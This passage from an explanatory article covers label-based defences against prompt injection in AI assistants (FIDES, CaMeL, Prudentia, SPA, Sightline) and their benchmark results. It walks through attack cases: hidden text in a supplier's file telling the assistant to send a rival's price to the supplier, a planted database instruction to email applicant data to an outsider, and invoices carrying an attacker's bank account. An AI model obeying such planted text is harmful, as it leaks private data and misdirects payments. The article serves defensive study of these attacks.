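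readers(A and B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

Suppose the employee, her manager and the finance team may read the quotation, but only the employee and her manager may read a rival's bid. Only those two people may then read a comparison of the documents. If hidden text contains an instruction to send the rival's price to the supplier, a rule that checks recipients against the list of permitted readers blocks the message because the supplier isn't on it.

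CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is similar. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's labels as a record of each value's sources and permitted readers. Before every action, ordinary program code checks the labels against a set of rules and allows or denies the action. The limits on tools and outbound traffic described earlier apply to everything an assistant does, whereas these rules can allow or block an email depending on the labels of the text it contains.

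### One request, step by step

Both systems build on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two models. One plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. Suppose the employee asks FIDES to summarise the quotation and email the summary to her manager:

1. The planning model receives her request and asks the software to read the file.
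2. The software stores the quotation's text under a name, such as "quotation-1", and labels it untrusted. The planning model sees only the name.
3. The planning model has the second model summarise quotation-1. The software stores the result as "summary-1", also untrusted.
4. The planning model asks to email summary-1 to the manager. The software checks that the decision to send and the recipient came from trusted material, and that the manager may read the text. It then sends the email.

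A hidden instruction in the quotation reaches only the second model, which can't send anything, but the instruction can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that hidden text could make the second model return an empty summary. A stricter rule could require the email's text to be trusted too, but the assistant could then never send a summary of a supplier's file.

The employee might want the summary sent to the contact address in the quotation. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that his original idea failed here because the second model finds the address, and an attacker can make it return a different one. CaMeL records that the address came from an untrusted file. If the address isn't already trusted under the user's rules, the software can ask the employee before sending anything.

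Some requests depend on what the file contains, such as "If the total is below 5,000, place the order". FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that such an answer can't carry an instruction, so the rules may let the planning model act on it. But if the page shows 9,200 and the extracted text contains 4,200, the second model can wrongly answer yes, and the planning model can then place the order.

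### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with corresponding attacks. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o without any attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
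| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In return, successful attacks fell from 152 against the ordinary agent to zero with the checks. The researchers reached both figures after reviewing the benchmark's results by hand. They didn't count attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data, so some summaries may still have been inaccurate.

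Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the rules forbid the planning model from scheduling a payment once it has read untrusted text. The supplier's registration form would have the same problem. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of stored texts. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, made fewer such mistakes, and with it FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

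CaMeL has even more trouble with such requests because it writes its whole plan before it reads anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested this kind of planning on agents that operate a computer. The planning worked better than expected, but tasks that depend on data the planner hasn't seen remained the main limitation.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider the usual comparison unfair because many agents ask the user to approve every action with consequences, and the benchmark doesn't penalize them for these requests. The researchers therefore measured how many tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. On OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, a new design that gives the planning model information about the labels and rules, 59.1%.

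By this measure, labels let an assistant do more work alone. The right comparison depends on the product. If the employee's current assistant asks before each email, labels would save her time. If it sends emails without asking, labels would stop some of the work it does now, including following the attacker's instructions.

### Keeping the label across agents and days

Labels protect later work only if they stay with the text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

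The first two agents handled the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. The Word attack depends on a similar mistake, because a colleague's assistant receives an outsider's text inside a file that appears to be the employee's own.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with their method. Attacks can therefore exploit the gap between agents, but they rarely succeeded in doing so in that test. Their method also reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the strongest models.

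A text can also be separated from its origin when an agent saves it for later use. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker has put a different bank account in the invoice, the agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the wrong person. SPA stores the original label with the saved details, so Tuesday's payment goes through the same check as if the agent had just read the invoice.

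In a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, this kept the attack success rate to 0.2%, but the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. On the ordinary benchmark, that share fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from legitimate tasks in which an action depends on outside data, such as paying an invoice.

Labels that last also spread to new documents. If the employee's report draws on a supplier's file, the report is labeled untrusted, and so is everything her colleagues make from it. After a year, most of the department's documents might carry the label, and the assistant could act on very few of them without asking.

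Part of this spread is unnecessary, because the software labels a result as untrusted even when the untrusted text had no effect on it. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and tries to identify which inputs influenced a result. Its method removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%, and kept the labels on almost all the results that an attack had influenced. This would help with reports produced while a supplier's file was merely open, and the infected quarterly report would rightly stay untrusted.

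### What a label can't settle

Someone still has to decide which sources to trust. Suppose the company labels all signed files from approved suppliers as trusted. An approved supplier can lie about its stock, and a thief who takes over the supplier's account can send an invoice with a new bank account number. The labels and signatures would be correct in both cases. To catch the false bank account number, the employee would have to compare it with earlier invoices or call the supplier on a phone number she already has.

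The alternative is to treat every outside file as untrusted and let the user make exceptions. In Prudentia, the agent can ask the user to vouch for a text, which then counts as trusted. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user who vouches for an email with ten tasks answers one question instead of approving ten actions.

That one answer also removes the protection from all ten actions, and even a careful user can get it wrong. The employee would normally open the quotation, read the page and vouch for what she saw, but the software would apply her answer to all the extracted text, including any hidden instructions. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the question to future work but suggest that it show the labels and the data's origin. For an uploaded file, the question should also show the text that the model will receive and mark any part that isn't visible on the page.
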